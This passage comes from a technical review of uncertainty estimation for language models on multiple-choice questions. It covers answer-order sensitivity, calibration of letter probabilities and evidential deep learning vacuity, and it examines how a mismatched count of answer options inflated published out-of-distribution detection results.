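Ok and colleagues also showed that the share of answers at each letter can fail to reveal instability. They asked every question once per rotation of the options. If a model always chooses the same option, its answers to that question are spread evenly across the letters, so only questions with changing answers can make the letter shares uneven. The standard deviation of those shares equals the flip rate, the proportion of questions whose chosen option changes, multiplied by how unevenly the changing answers fall across the letters. A flip rate of 40% with an unevenness of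 0.05 gives the same standard deviation, 0.02, as a flip rate of 10% with an unevenness of 0.20. A model can even choose all four letters equally often and still change many of its answers.

Dividing out each model's estimated letter preference reduced the average effect on accuracy from 16.7 to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged. A fixed preference for certain letters therefore explains only part of the problem. The remaining changes depend on the question, so subtracting a constant from each letter's logit would probably not make an evidential model meet the condition.

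More accurate models changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. This is partly arithmetic, because if a model answers the same question differently in different orders, at least one of those answers must be wrong. With four options and 90% accuracy, the flip rate cannot exceed 40%. But the changes also clustered on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities, even among questions that a model got wrong in every order. Order therefore matters most when the model is already uncertain, which is also when a measure of ignorance is most useful.

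The strongest models are much more stable on questions they can answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of the answers from frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and 25% to 30% of those from small models. The small models switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so their accuracy hardly changed.

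High accuracy can also hide a preference, because a small preference seldom changes the answer when a model gets nearly everything right. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test that gave four commercial models every ordering of the options and detected position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asks models to choose a course of action in hypothetical crises and shuffles the five options each time. Over 29,580 runs in its escalation scenarios, Claude chose the option labelled A 22.1% of the time, which is slightly more than an equal share of 20% but a far larger difference than chance would explain.

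Some researchers treat order sensitivity as a useful signal. In *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024) gave models 451 three-option psychology questions, with the options in all six orders. They measured uncertainty by the share of orders in which a model chose each option. In *Maya a1*, accuracy was 42% on questions whose answers changed with the order and 79% on the rest. Variation across orders can thus indicate that a model doesn't know the answer. But measuring it takes several runs, and the appeal of an evidential method is that it needs only one.

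### The first token and the written answer

Evidential methods use only the first token, but a model writing freely may begin with "Based on" and then choose an option that was not the most probable letter at the first position. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that the nuanced replies of newer models make first-token scoring unreliable. According to *Bits or permutations?*, *Look at the Text* found that when the first-token and written answers disagree, the written answer is more robust to reordering the options.

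Evidential fine-tuning probably reduces the mismatch between a model's letter and its written answer, because it trains the model to give a letter immediately. It also hides any remaining mismatch, because there is no written answer to compare with the letter. Measuring the mismatch would require letting the fine-tuned model answer in words and counting how often it chose a different option.

Even when the chosen letter is right, the probabilities of the letters may be unreliable. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) showed that these probabilities can change greatly while the chosen letter stays the same. McNamara also cites *Uncertainty Quantification for Multiple-Choice Questions is Just One-Token Deep*, a 2025 conference paper from an overlapping team, for the concern that multiple-choice outputs may reflect variation in decoding more than uncertainty.

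### The case for letter probabilities

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence that letter probabilities can be informative. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on benchmarks including MMLU, TruthfulQA and BIG-bench. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often each answer was right. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

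Kadavath and colleagues think the lettered format helps. Without a list of options, a model has to divide its probability among many ways of saying the same thing, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". With letters, each answer is a single token. On this view, letters work well for expressing uncertainty because they have no content of their own.

These were pretrained models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. Those models looked poorly calibrated, but adjusting a single temperature largely corrected this on several of the tests. Akturk and colleagues found that temperature scaling often helps after fine-tuning on small datasets too.

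But good calibration does not show that evidence moves with the options when they are reordered. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 90 are right, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.7, of which 70 are right. Its calibration error is zero. If reordering the options lowers the confidence of 70 right answers in the first group to 0.7 and raises that of the 70 right answers in the second group to 0.9, the error is still zero, although confidence has changed by 0.2 on 140 of the 200 questions.

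Fine-tuning could make a model less sensitive to the order of the options. If the correct answers in the training data are spread evenly over the letters, a fixed preference for A raises the loss, so training should weaken that preference. Li and colleagues also adapted the attention layers, where Wiegreffe and colleagues located symbol binding, so their training could improve binding too. But a loss computed on one ordering at a time has no term that compares the evidence for copper when it is option B with the evidence for copper when it is option D. If each question's options always appear in the same order, the model can also memorise the correct letter without improving its binding.

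More training may change the amount of evidence even after the model has learned the format. Wiegreffe and colleagues followed Olmo 7B through pretraining and found that the gaps between the letters' logits kept growing. In an evidential output, this growth could raise S if the correct letter's logit rises, or lower S if the other logits fall.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried a measure that does not use letters. They trained an added output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The class "I can answer this" keeps its meaning from one input to the next, as "cat" does in image classification, so this measure avoids the binding problem. The score rose when they added relevant source material to the prompt. The output still has to generalise to unfamiliar questions. After training on trivia, it could partly distinguish the mathematics and coding problems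 that the model could solve from those it could not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks.

### When the model reasons first

Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the probability of the final letter means. It is no longer the probability of B given the question. It is the probability of B given the question and one particular piece of reasoning, r. To recover the original quantity, one would have to add up the results for every possible piece of reasoning:

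P(B | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(B | question, r)

Suppose a model works through the conduction question ten times. It concludes that copper conducts best in seven runs and that iron does in the other three. In every run, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the letter that matches its conclusion. The final letter looks almost certain each time, but the probability that the model will choose copper is only about 0.7.

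The exact sum has far too many terms to compute, so a common approximation is to sample several answers and measure how often they agree. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) compared this with scores from the answer's own tokens, on tasks that included written mathematics problems. In three sets of results, confidence based on the average entropy of the answer tokens had a calibration error of 41% to 48%, while agreement between samples had an error of 15% to 21%. Entropy still carried information about correctness, since it separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79 for entropy and 0.77 to 0.78 for agreement.

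These problems did not have lettered options, but the same difficulty should affect letters. Once the text contains "copper conducts best", the model only has to find copper in the list and copy its label, B. High evidence for B would then mainly show that the reasoning had reached a clear conclusion, since a mistaken argument for iron, option A, could produce just as much evidence for A.

Reasoning did not remove the letter preferences that Zheng and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MMLU, it only reduced the standard deviation across letters from 5.5 to 4.5 points. Newer models reason far better, so such a small reduction may no longer be typical.

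An evidential output could also be trained on the position after the reasoning, using the correctness of the final answer as the training signal. It might then learn to give less evidence after a weak argument. Li and colleagues and McNamara do not test this, because their models answer without reasoning first.

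## What happens to the scores when an option is added or removed?

OpenBookQA questions have four options and CommonsenseQA questions have five. Vacuity is K/S, where K is the number of options. Adding an option increases both K and S, because each option adds a prior term of one to S. Vacuity therefore depends on the number of options as well as on the evidence.

### Adding a fifth option

If a model gives one of four options evidence of 16 and the others none, the Dirichlet parameters are (17, 1, 1, 1), S is 20 and the vacuity is 0.20. The table shows how adding a fifth option affects the scores if the evidence for the first four stays the same. Normalised entropy is the entropy of the expected probabilities divided by its maximum, log K, so it lies between 0 and 1.

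| Change | S | Vacuity | Maximum probability | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (four options) | 20 | 0.200 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Fifth option with no evidence | 21 | 0.238 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Fifth option with a logit of 0 | 21.69 | 0.230 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Fifth option with evidence of 4 | 25 | 0.200 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Fifth option with evidence of 16 | 37 | 0.135 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| K changed to 5 in the numerator only | 20 | 0.250 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

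The vacuity column shows K/S, which is one divided by the average parameter, because S is the sum of the K parameters. The average in the example is 5, so adding an option with a parameter below 5 raises vacuity, and adding one with a parameter above 5 lowers it. McNamara shows that vacuity stays the same only if the new parameter equals the average, which here means evidence of 4.

An empty option raises vacuity by the largest factor when the model has a lot of evidence. If S is very large, adding 1 to it barely changes it, so vacuity rises by nearly the full factor of 5/4. If there is no evidence, the average parameter is already 1, so vacuity stays at 1. An application that accepted answers with a vacuity below 0.22 would accept the four-option answer in the example, but reject it if the question also listed an empty option.

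Adding a tempting wrong option has the opposite effect. With evidence of 16 for a second answer, vacuity falls to 0.135 and the maximum probability falls to 0.46. Vacuity indicates less ignorance because the total evidence has grown, even though the model is now evenly split between two answers.

The last row describes code that uses the wrong K in the numerator and leaves S unchanged. The result is no longer a share of belief, because an output with no evidence would have a vacuity of 5/4, which is more than 1.

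Code can also read the logit for E on a four-option question, because E is in the vocabulary whether or not the prompt lists it. Softplus turns a logit of 0 into evidence of 0.69, and the evidence drops below 0.01 only when the logit is below about −4.6, so an unused letter rarely counts as an option with almost no evidence. In the earlier question about electrical conduction, S was 8.46 and the average parameter was 2.12. Including an unused E with a logit of 0 would raise the vacuity from 0.47 to 0.49, but a logit above 0.72 would lower it below 0.47, because E's parameter would then exceed the average.

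### When the ranking survives

Tests of out-of-distribution detection depend only on how the scores rank the questions, so a change in vacuity doesn't affect the results if it preserves this ranking. McNamara proves two propositions about when the ranking stays the same.

The first concerns m empty options added to every question, familiar and unfamiliar alike. Vacuity changes from K/S to

u′ = (K + m) / (S + m)

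All the questions have the same K and the same m, so u′ depends only on S, and a larger S still means a lower vacuity. Substituting S = K/u gives the new score in terms of the old one:

u′ = u(K + m) / (K + mu)

This increases with u, so any two questions keep their order. AUROC and AUPR stay exactly the same.

The other proposition concerns a larger K in the numerator for the unfamiliar questions only. Raising K from four to five multiplies their vacuities by 1.25 and leaves those of the familiar questions unchanged. Suppose three familiar questions have vacuities of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, and three unfamiliar ones have the same values. The AUROC is then 0.5. Raising K changes the unfamiliar questions' vacuities to 0.225, 0.25 and 0.275, which all exceed every familiar value, so the AUROC becomes 1.

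The effect is smaller when the scores are more spread out. If both groups had vacuities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the same factor of 1.25 would raise the AUROC only to 0.67.

Adding a true empty option to the unfamiliar questions, which also raises S by one, can change the order too. An unfamiliar question's vacuity rises from 0.20 to 0.238, overtaking a familiar question at 0.22. As the number of empty options m grows, (K + m)/(S + m) approaches 1 however much evidence there is, so an experimenter could bring the AUROC as close to 1 as they like without improving the model.

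McNamara demonstrated this with Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with plain EDL. The unfamiliar questions came from the harder half of ARC. She kept the model's evidence for the four real options unchanged and added empty options to the calculation. Familiar questions were the positives for AUPR, so the chance level is 0.30.

| Options counted: familiar questions | Options counted: unfamiliar questions | AUROC | AUPR |
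|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.581 | 0.346 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.851 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.914 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 | The same number | 0.581 | 0.346 |

Adding the first empty option has by far the largest effect, because it moves the scores of most unfamiliar questions past those of the familiar questions they overlapped with. Changing only the numerator from four to five gave nearly the same AUROC, 0.859. Mismatches of this kind also occurred in published evaluations.

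The guarantee for matched lists applies only to empty options. Suppose two four-option questions have S values of 20 and 21, and the code adds the letter E to both. If E has a parameter of 4 for the first question and 1 for the second, the totals become 24 and 22, and the order reverses. McNamara also warns that two datasets whose questions have different numbers of options do not become comparable just because the code uses the same K for both.

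### The evidence needed for a confident answer

Wang derived a bound that shows how the number of classes limits confidence. If every Dirichlet parameter is at least 1, the K − 1 parameters for the other classes add up to at least K − 1. The largest parameter is then at most S − (K − 1), and dividing by S gives

maximum probability ≤ 1 − (K − 1)/S

A maximum probability of at least 1 − ε therefore requires

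S ≥ (K − 1)/ε

The minimum is enough when no other class has any evidence. This is the limit that vacuity places on the expected probabilities, written in terms of S.

| Options | Minimum S for a probability of 0.90 | Evidence at that minimum | Minimum S for a probability of 0.99 | Evidence at that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 26 | 300 | 296 |
| 5 | 40 | 35 | 400 | 395 |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 900 | 890 |

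Adding an option raises the evidence a model needs to be 90% confident in an answer, even if the model gives the new option no evidence. When all the evidence goes to the correct answer, the model needs 26 units with four options, 35 with five and 80 with ten.

Wang notes that tying confidence to evidence in this way can be useful, because the concentration automatically falls when the probabilities spread out on unfamiliar inputs.

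### Where the dependence on K comes from

Subjective logic, from which EDL takes its definition of vacuity, has a separate quantity called the prior weight, W. It sets how much evidence the prior is worth. With a base rate a_i for each class, the formulas are

α_i = e_i + a_i W and u = W / (W + total evidence)

Gao and colleagues explain that EDL gives every class a base rate of 1/K and sets W equal to K. The prior term for every class is then K × 1/K = 1, so an output without evidence is a flat Dirichlet distribution. McNamara quotes Gao and colleagues, who call the resulting K/S "somewhat arbitrary".

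Subjective logic does not require the prior weight W to equal the number of classes K. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) gives the example of a classifier with W = K = 100 that has evidence of 100 for one class and none for the rest. Its expected probability for that class is only 101/200, or about 0.5. The paper describes the choice of W as a trade-off, because a small W makes the probabilities depend mostly on how the evidence divides among the classes, while a large W makes them depend more on its amount. When W is set equal to K, adding an option therefore makes the probabilities depend more on the amount of evidence, and removing one has the opposite effect.

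Subjective logic commonly uses a fixed weight of 2, which gives a flat distribution when there are two outcomes. With evidence of 16 for one option, the vacuity is 2/18, or 0.11, both before and after an option with no evidence is added. The table compares the two choices of weight for the same evidence.

| Options | Vacuity, W = K | Vacuity, W = 2 | Maximum probability, W = K | Maximum probability, W = 2 |
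|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.89 |

Under the fixed weight, the minimum S for a probability of 0.90 also grows much more slowly, from 15 with four options to 16 with five and 18 with ten, and it never exceeds 20 however many options there are.

A drawback of a fixed weight is that an output without evidence no longer gives a flat distribution. With four options, each prior term is 0.5, so the density is highest near the corners, where one option has nearly all the probability. That may suit questions with a single right answer, but it represents ignorance differently. A fixed weight also doesn't cancel evidence for an unused letter, so including E with a logit of 0 lowers the vacuity from 0.111 to 0.107.

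The method in *Evidential Transformation Network* learns the prior term during training, and R-EDL makes it adjustable. But R-EDL uses the same term for every class, so W still grows with K unless someone readjusts the term. With a term of 0.5 and total evidence of 16, adding a fifth option with no evidence raises the vacuity from 2/18 (0.11) to 2.5/18.5 (0.14).

Training can also make vacuity depend on the number of options, because the target concentration that Shen and colleagues derived for the logarithmic loss, K + 1/λ, contains K. With a penalty weight λ of 1/16, the target vacuity is 0.20 for four options, 0.24 for five and 0.38 for ten. A model trained on questions with different numbers of options would therefore learn to give higher vacuity to longer lists, even if it were equally accurate on every subject.

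### Counting the colours in a bag

Statisticians discussed this problem long before evidential networks. Walley (1996) considers someone who draws a few marbles from a bag and wants to predict the colour of the next one, but cannot list the possible outcomes in advance because nobody knows which colours are in the bag. Walley proposes an invariance principle, which states that inferences from the observations should not depend on the list of categories used to describe them.

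A flat Dirichlet prior violates this principle. Suppose one of six draws is red. The flat prior adds one imaginary observation of each colour on the list, so the probability that the next marble is red is

(1 + 1) / (6 + K)

If the list is just "red" and "any other colour", the probability is 2/8, or 0.25. If the list is red, green and blue, the probability is 2/9, or 0.22. With ten colours on the list, it is 2/16, or 0.125. The draws are the same in all three cases, so the probability changes only because the list does.

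Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, fixes the total prior weight, s, and considers every way of dividing it among the colours. Each colour then gets a range of probabilities instead of a single one. At one extreme, none of the prior weight goes to red, and at the other extreme all of it does:

1 / (6 + s) ≤ probability of red ≤ (1 + s) / (6 + s)

For s = 1, the range is 0.14 to 0.29. Neither end depends on how many colours are on the list.

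*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) gives the width of the range after n observations as s/(n + s). This is the formula for vacuity with a fixed prior weight, where n is the total evidence and s is W. Bernard suggests an s of 1 or 2 and interprets it as the number of observations needed to halve the width. In EDL, halving the vacuity therefore takes four units of evidence for a four-option question and ten for a ten-option question.

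Even with a fixed weight, the probability of a single category depends on the list of categories. If a weight s of 1 is divided equally among the colour categories, the probability of red is 0.21 with two categories and 0.16 with ten. Of the standard single priors that Bernard compares, only the one with a weight of zero avoids this. But if the first marble drawn is red, that prior gives red a probability of 1 on every later draw.

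The analogy with answer options is limited because adding an option can change which answer is right, whereas splitting "any other colour" into green and blue leaves the contents of the bag unchanged. Walley's principle therefore applies most clearly to options that the model can rule out. For example, adding wood to the list of materials in the conduction question is no reason to assign more ignorance to a model that can identify wood as an insulator.

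### Maximum probability and normalised entropy

Scores based on the expected probabilities, like vacuity, depend on the number of options. Adding an option with no evidence raises S by one, which slightly lowers the probability of the favoured answer. The maximum probability also cannot fall below 1/K. A model without any evidence has a maximum probability of 0.25 on a four-option question and 0.20 on a five-option one, so the same confidence threshold means something different for each.

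Dividing entropy by log K corrects only its upper limit. Normalised entropy is always 1 for equal probabilities and 0 for certainty, but values in between still change when an option is added or removed. In the opening example, an empty fifth option raised the normalised entropy from 0.42 to 0.47.

McNamara's result about matched lists does not extend to either score. The table shows how adding an empty fifth option affects the original output, (17, 1, 1, 1), and one with similar probabilities but ten times the concentration, (169, 11, 10, 10).

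| Dirichlet parameters | Maximum probability: four options | Maximum probability: five options | Normalised entropy: four options | Normalised entropy: five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (17, 1, 1, 1) | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| (169, 11, 10, 10) | 0.845 | 0.841 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The ranking of the two outputs reverses on both scores, because the extra prior term has a much larger effect when S is 20 than when it is 200. Normalised entropy rises for the first output and falls for the second, which has hardly changed but now has its entropy divided by log 5 instead of log 4. The AUROC of these scores can therefore change even if an experimenter adds the same number of empty options to every question.

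Softmax probabilities have no prior term, so the effect of adding an option depends mainly on its logit, and an option with a very low logit has almost no effect. For the original conduction question, adding an option with a logit of −10 leaves copper's softmax probability at 0.90, while adding one with a logit of 0 lowers it to 0.86.

Which scores change also depends on the type of coding error. If the code uses the wrong K only in the numerator of vacuity, as in one of McNamara's tests, vacuity changes but maximum probability and normalised entropy stay the same. If the code also reads the logit for an unused option E, all three scores change.

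### Deleting a class and editing a prompt

So far, the evidence for the original options has stayed fixed, which is how a Dirichlet distribution behaves when someone removes a class. If the parameters are (17, 1, 1, 1, 5) and the fifth class is ruled out, the relative probabilities of the remaining classes follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (17, 1, 1, 1). Bernard calls this the restriction property. K and S change, but the remaining classes keep their parameters, so the first class is still 17 times as probable as the second.

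An image classifier has the same property. It computes its logit for cat from the photograph, which contains no list of classes, so that logit stays the same if an experimenter ignores the output for truck.

Ignoring a language model's logit for option E removes a class without changing the other logits. But deleting option E from the prompt can change all of them, because the model then processes different text, and the final layer computes the logits for all the letters from the same hidden state.

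Some of these changes are desirable. In the conduction question, copper is the best conductor among iron, copper, rubber and glass, but silver conducts better. If someone adds silver as option E, a model that knows this should give E a high logit and also reduce the logit for copper, because the evidence for copper was only that it was the best of the original four options.

Suppose silver is added as a fifth option with a logit of 4. If the other logits stay at 0.5, 3, −1 and −2, the vacuity and the expected probability of silver are both 0.37. If the logit for copper also falls from 3 to 1, both figures rise to 0.43. Adding a fifth parameter to the original Dirichlet distribution would not account for the fall in copper's logit. McNamara cites related work suggesting that models may choose the least incorrect option, which would also make an option's score depend on its competitors.

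Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the question's subject. Deleting iron from position A moves copper from B to A, so a bias toward certain letters can change copper's evidence. Adding an option at the end leaves the other options' letters unchanged but introduces E, which four-option training did not cover. The evidential loss used for OpenBookQA uses only the logits for A to D, so it sets no target for E's logit. Training can still change that logit because the letters depend on shared parts of the model.

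A reasonable requirement is that an option the model can rule out should leave the evidence for the others unchanged. If L is the original list and x is such an option, then

e(o, L) = e(o, L + x)

for every option o in L. An experimenter could test this by adding wood as option E, so that the original materials keep their letters, and comparing the four original logits before and after. Repeating the test with silver would show how the model responds to a real competitor. If wood changed nothing except K and its own small amount of evidence, a fixed prior weight would remove most of the effect on vacuity. If it also shifted the other logits, and by different amounts for different questions, no correction based on K alone could undo the change.

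McNamara's closest test uses CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five options. She treated these questions as unfamiliar inputs for a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, and scored them over either five letters or four. With plain EDL on Llama3-8B, going from five letters to four lowered the AUROC of maximum probability from 0.871 to 0.602, and that of normalised entropy from 0.830 to 0.602. Drops this large suggest that neither score is safe to compare across lists of different lengths. However, to score four letters she had to remove the questions whose correct answer was E, about a fifth of the total, so both the options and the questions changed. For her other datasets, she kept the questions fixed and changed only the classes in the calculation, which cannot show how a distractor alters the model's evidence for the remaining options.

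## How much did mismatched option counts inflate published results?

Li and colleagues tested whether IB-EDL could detect unfamiliar questions by fine-tuning models on OpenBookQA and then giving them questions from ARC and CommonsenseQA. With Llama3-8B, vacuity separated OpenBookQA from the other datasets with AUROCs of 0.855 to 0.948, while the maximum probability of an ordinary fine-tuned model gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.64. However, the released code scored the OpenBookQA questions over four answer letters and all the unfamiliar questions over five. When McNamara scored the ARC questions over four letters, most of the apparent success on ARC disappeared.

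### Where the fifth letter came from

McNamara tried to reproduce the results for Llama3-8B. The released code gave AUROCs close to the published ones, but her own implementation did not, for either vacuity or maximum probability. She traced the difference to the released data-preparation code, which set the number of labels to five for both halves of ARC, although 99.52% of ARC questions have four options. For those questions, the code read the logit for E, which the prompt did not offer, and included it in both K and S.

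CommonsenseQA has five options, so its option-count setting was correct. But comparing five-option questions with four-option ones still mixes the effect of unfamiliar questions with the effect of the number of options. None of the three main tests compared questions with the same number of options.

According to McNamara, the ARC setting appears to have originated in the code for Laplace-LoRA, the Bayesian method of Yang and colleagues. IB-EDL inherited it, and so did C-LoRA, a later Bayesian method in which the uncertainty about the fine-tuned weights depends on the input.

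The setting probably did much less harm in the other two studies. Yang and colleagues discuss their results on unfamiliar data in terms of calibration error and negative log-likelihood. *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two measures and accuracy. Each measure uses one dataset at a time, so an extra letter cannot distort a ranking of familiar questions against unfamiliar ones. The extra letter could still lower the model's confidence a little, but it is unlikely to explain the larger differences between methods. For example, when Llama2-7B was trained on OpenBookQA and tested on the harder half of ARC, its calibration error was 25.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 8.8% with C-LoRA.

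Scoring five letters also does little harm when a model trains and tests only on ARC, because K is then the same for every question and the model can learn that E is almost never right. The serious problem comes from comparing the resulting vacuities with those from a dataset scored over four letters.

### The corrected scores

McNamara ran the released code on Llama3-8B with five and four answer letters, using both IB-EDL and plain EDL. She added mathematics questions from MMLU as a further demonstration. Li and colleagues had correctly scored those over four letters, so her five-letter result does not correct anything they published. The table gives the AUROC of vacuity.

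| Unfamiliar questions | IB-EDL: published | IB-EDL: five letters | IB-EDL: four letters | Plain EDL: five letters | Plain EDL: four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder half | 0.926 | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.866 | 0.601 |
| ARC, easier half | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.855 | 0.546 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.873 | 0.650 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.918 |

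Guessing gives 0.5, so IB-EDL's advantage over guessing on the harder half of ARC fell from 0.467 to 0.170. The extra letter accounted for about 64% of the apparent ability to detect those questions. On the easier half, the share was 79%, and the AUPR fell from 0.943 to 0.238, not far above its chance level of 0.174.

The other scores fell too. With IB-EDL, the AUROC of maximum probability dropped from 0.937 to 0.674 on the harder half of ARC and from 0.933 to 0.595 on the easier half. The AUROC of normalised entropy dropped from 0.914 to 0.675 on the harder half. The released code included E's parameter in S, so it understated the model's confidence on ARC questions but not on OpenBookQA questions.

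The ARC comparisons isolate the effect of the number of letters because McNamara changed it without changing the questions. For CommonsenseQA, the questions changed too, so we can't tell from the fall from 0.941 to 0.597 how much of the original result came from the number of options.

On mathematics, Li and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.936 with four letters, but McNamara got 0.865 with the same number, so the letter count cannot explain the difference. Li and colleagues averaged three training runs, whereas each of McNamara's figures comes from one, so variation between runs may explain it. The five-letter results also differ from the published ones, most of all on CommonsenseQA, but the fall on ARC is far larger than these discrepancies. An earlier version of McNamara's paper, with somewhat different figures, had a similar drop on the harder half of ARC, from 0.947 to 0.642.

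In the published results, IB-EDL's vacuity supposedly separated OpenBookQA from the easier half of ARC slightly better than from advanced mathematics. This was odd because OpenBookQA and the easier half of ARC both consist largely of elementary science questions. The pattern was stronger for VID, another evidential method in the comparison, whose vacuity had an AUROC of 0.90 on both halves of ARC but only 0.67 on mathematics. With ordinary fine-tuning, the AUROCs of maximum probability were in the expected order, at 0.58 on the easier half of ARC and 0.91 on mathematics. The mathematics questions were the only unfamiliar ones with the same number of answer letters as OpenBookQA.

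### A separate implementation and a newer model

McNamara's earlier test with empty options shows that the number of options alone can raise the AUROC this much. She generated its predictions with her own implementation, which reads only four logits for ARC and MMLU questions. To imitate the mismatch in her other tests on these datasets, she changed K from four to five in the numerator of vacuity and left S unchanged. She repeated the whole procedure with a newer open model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, to check that the effect was not specific to Llama3-8B. The table again gives the AUROC of vacuity.

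| Model and unfamiliar questions | IB-EDL: K = 5 | IB-EDL: K = 4 | Plain EDL: K = 5 | Plain EDL: K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, ARC, harder half | 0.976 | 0.631 | 0.859 | 0.581 |
| Llama3-8B, ARC, easier half | 0.972 | 0.545 | 0.840 | 0.494 |
| Llama3-8B, MMLU mathematics | 0.939 | 0.723 | 0.952 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ARC, harder half | 0.987 | 0.483 | 0.872 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ARC, easier half | 0.985 | 0.406 | 0.863 | 0.376 |
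| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU mathematics | 0.961 | 0.717 | 0.945 | 0.881 |

The most extreme result is for Qwen3.5-9B with IB-EDL on the easier half of ARC. With the correct K, the AUROC was 0.406, so unfamiliar questions usually had lower vacuity than familiar ones. Using a mismatched K in the formula, with nothing else changed, raised the AUROC to a nearly perfect 0.985.

As expected, changing K did not affect maximum probability in these tests. For Llama3-8B with IB-EDL, its AUROC on the harder half of ARC was 0.629 at both values of K. This confirms that the model had not become better at separating the datasets.

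The mismatch inflated IB-EDL's results on ARC more than plain EDL's. A larger K changes the ranking more when the vacuities are close together. IB-EDL restrains the model's confidence by penalising very large evidence, which probably makes its vacuities vary less between questions than plain EDL's.

### Did the extra letter change the comparison between methods?

The mismatch may have affected comparisons between methods, although McNamara remarks that it did not. Li and colleagues scored every method they compared over the same letters, but the same change in scoring can raise one method's AUROC more than another's.

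Her own results show that the mismatch can change the gap between the two evidential methods, and even which one appears better. On ARC, across both implementations and both models, IB-EDL led plain EDL by 10 to 13 percentage points with the wrong number of options and by only 2 to 7 points with the right one. On mathematics, plain EDL led by 5 to 18 points with the option count set to four, but IB-EDL led in two of the three comparisons with it set to five.

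The distortion is probably larger in comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. An unused letter with a very low logit hardly affects softmax probabilities, but its prior term still lowers an evidential model's maximum probability, from 0.85 to 0.81 in the earlier example with parameters of (17, 1, 1, 1). The extra letter can therefore make an evidential model look less confident on every unfamiliar question.

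The original Llama3-8B results fit this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning had AUROCs of 63.12% and 58.11% on the harder and easier halves of ARC, and IB-EDL's published AUROCs using vacuity were 29 and 37 points higher. McNamara's corrected AUROCs for IB-EDL, 67.0% and 59.6%, are only about 4 points and 1 point above the published baseline. This suggests that nearly all of IB-EDL's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in these tests came from the extra letter.

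That conclusion is an inference, since McNamara did not rescore the ordinary fine-tuned model. The baseline and corrected results also come from different training runs. The results for Mistral-7B look similar (60.4% and 53.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, 88.5% and 94.3% for IB-EDL's vacuity), but nobody has published corrected figures for that model either.

Results for R-EDL, which replaces the added 1 with an adjustable number, also hint at inflation. With Llama3-8B, its published vacuity AUROCs on the two halves of ARC were 73.6% and 68.8%, lower than plain EDL's 79.0% and 74.8%. A number below 1 would give an unused letter less probability and so reduce the inflation, but other differences between the methods could also explain the lower scores.

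Llama2-7B fits the pattern less well. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 76.1% on the harder half of ARC and 72.2% on the easier half, much higher than with Llama3-8B. The 76.1% on the harder half was also higher than plain EDL's 74.9% for vacuity and 68.4% for maximum probability, despite any help the extra letter gave EDL.

One possible reason is that the ARC questions were harder for Llama2-7B, which would justify lower confidence on them. In the experiments by Rahmati and colleagues, the ordinary fine-tuned version of that model answered 81.6% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, but only 73.9% of the easier ARC questions and 67.7% of the harder ones. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that Llama3-8B was almost as accurate on the easier ARC questions (88.1%) as on OpenBookQA (88.6%).

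The extra letter may also have helped the softmax version of Llama2-7B. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so a tiny probability for E can matter when most of them are very close to 1. A fall from 0.999999 to 0.99995 is negligible for calibration, but it could rank an unfamiliar question below hundreds of familiar ones. Rescoring the ordinary models over four letters would show how large the effect is.

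The mathematics questions provide a fairer comparison, because Li and colleagues scored them over the correct number of letters. Ordinary fine-tuning had an AUROC of 91.4% and IB-EDL had 93.6% with either vacuity or maximum probability. The difference of about 2 points is far smaller than the differences on ARC. In McNamara's run of the released code, IB-EDL's maximum probability also reached 91.4%, and its vacuity only 86.5%. (Li and colleagues name Llama2-7B in their description of this test, but Llama3-8B in the heading of the results.)

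The original experiments therefore do not establish that IB-EDL detects unfamiliar questions much better than ordinary fine-tuning does. It may have a small advantage, but measuring that would require rerunning all the methods with matched option counts.

### A two-class model tested on ten classes

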